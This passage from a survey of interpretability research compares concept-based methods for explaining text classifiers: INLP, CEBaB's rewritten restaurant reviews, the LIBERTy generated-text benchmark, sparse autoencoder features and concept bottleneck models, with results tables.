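Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem with real text. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained the classifier on examples that all had the same value for the concept, so it could not have learned to rely on the concept. They then applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction. Whenever the concept and the class were correlated in the data used for the removal, accuracy eventually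 fell to chance. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem, since in artificial sentences where the team could change the concept directly, a classifier sometimes depended on it more after a partial removal than before.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* avoids relying on probes by having people rewrite the text. Paid crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, each time changing only the description of the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a worker might call the lobster terrible or remove any mention of the food. The result was 15,089 texts. Five other people checked each text and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. Of the edits, 99% achieved their goal.

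Running a classifier on both versions of a review gives the actual effect of the change. For a BERT classifier that predicts the star rating, changing an aspect from negative to positive had the following average effects.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

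The creators consider the two columns well aligned, and the order of the aspects is the same. But BERT gave service and ambiance about 40% more weight than people did, possibly because restaurants with good service often have good food too, so the classifier attributed some of the food's effect to the service.

The main experiment tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect on individual reviews without using the rewritten version. A simple baseline estimates the effect of bad food on the lobster review by comparing the classifier's output for that review with its output for another diner's review that has bad food, good decor and rude service. This baseline did best on both the direction and the size of the effects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did worse. Although Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP can damage a classifier that never used the concept, INLP matched the baseline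 on direction but not on size.

The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage. The baseline knows which change the worker made and uses additional classifiers to label all four aspects, while TCAV receives neither. TCAV also measures a rate of change at one point, and replacing good food with bad food is a large change. Still, an analyst who wants to know what would happen if the food were bad needs the effect of that whole change, and a similar review gives a better estimate of it.

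### Generated texts with known causes

CEBaB covers only short reviews and four aspects. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark with three tasks: predicting violence against nurses from interviews, diseases from forum posts, and the quality of job applicants from personal statements. The texts average more than 300 words, and each task has at least eight concepts.

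The team first wrote down rules for how the concepts influence one another. In the job task, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. A program draws values for all the concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text that fits them, using a given outline and some personal details. To change an applicant's gender, the program recalculates everything that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new text with the same outline and details. The measured effect therefore includes the effects of any resulting change in education, unlike in a test that changes only the gender and keeps the rest of the application fixed.

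The table shows average results for explanations of individual predictions by five models. A perfect explanation has an error of 0. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranked the effects of two changes. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text, chosen by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Text with the same predicted concepts, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
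| Similar text, chosen by a general language model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Text rewritten by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept removed from the activations (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching, which finds a similar text, was again the best approach. On CEBaB, rewriting by a language model had worked better than matching, but on the new benchmark it ranked effects no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits in CEBaB, whereas the new benchmark requires them to follow the rules that produced the texts.

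They tested a combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV only on global explanations. In the two examples they show, it identified just one of the three most important concepts. For a model that predicted diseases, sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness mattered most, but the combination selected dizziness, a blocked nose and weakness. The best matching method found all three.

The benchmark also measures how strongly the models themselves respond to a change. Changing an applicant's gender had about half as much effect on GPT-4o as on DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the task (0.21 against 0.43). Toker and colleagues believe that developers trained such general models to ignore demographic details. A simpler possible explanation is that the team used GPT-4o to write the texts but did not train it to predict quality from them, so it could not learn the invented links between gender and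 quality. In the violence task, however, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than the other four models did.

### Learned features and concept bottlenecks

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find what a text classifier responds to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied them to a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Some of the influential features responded to medical or academic terms, and others to "he" or to female names. The researchers could not interpret the model's individual neurons this way. In a procedure called SHIFT, a person reviews the influential features and switches off those that should not matter for the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the person with an automatic search for the features that contribute most to predicting gender. It reports that switching these off reduced a classifier's dependence on gender more than a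 method based on concept bottlenecks did. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster alternative to SHIFT that needs fewer features.

Switching a feature off tests whether the classifier uses it, but a person or a program still has to decide which features are irrelevant. A feature that responds to the word "women" might reveal a doctor's gender in one biography and a specialty in women's health in another.

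*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for examining such features. In a classifier of news topics, one feature responds to sports statistics. Users can easily catch a wrong name for a feature by typing in their own sentences and seeing whether they activate it. The tool also plots the feature's strength against the predicted probability of each topic. The plot only shows correlation, so a feature that occurs with sports news but doesn't influence the prediction would look important too.

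Concept bottlenecks for text became practical once language models could supply the concepts and their labels. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes two designs. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to judge the concepts in each text, while CB-LLM compares vectors for the concepts and the text. A drawback, according to the paper, is that the resulting concepts, such as "personal threats" and "irony or sarcasm", mix topics, targets and styles. The paper's own model for hate speech instead uses simple adjectives, which people can check more easily.

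Most of these designs have a single concept step, near the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead places concept steps in several layers of a language model, so that an auditor can follow a prediction through the network. More steps also mean more concept values that could leak other information. Rewritten reviews like those in CEBaB would test for leakage directly, because if a rewrite changes only what the review says about the service, the value for "good food" should stay the same.
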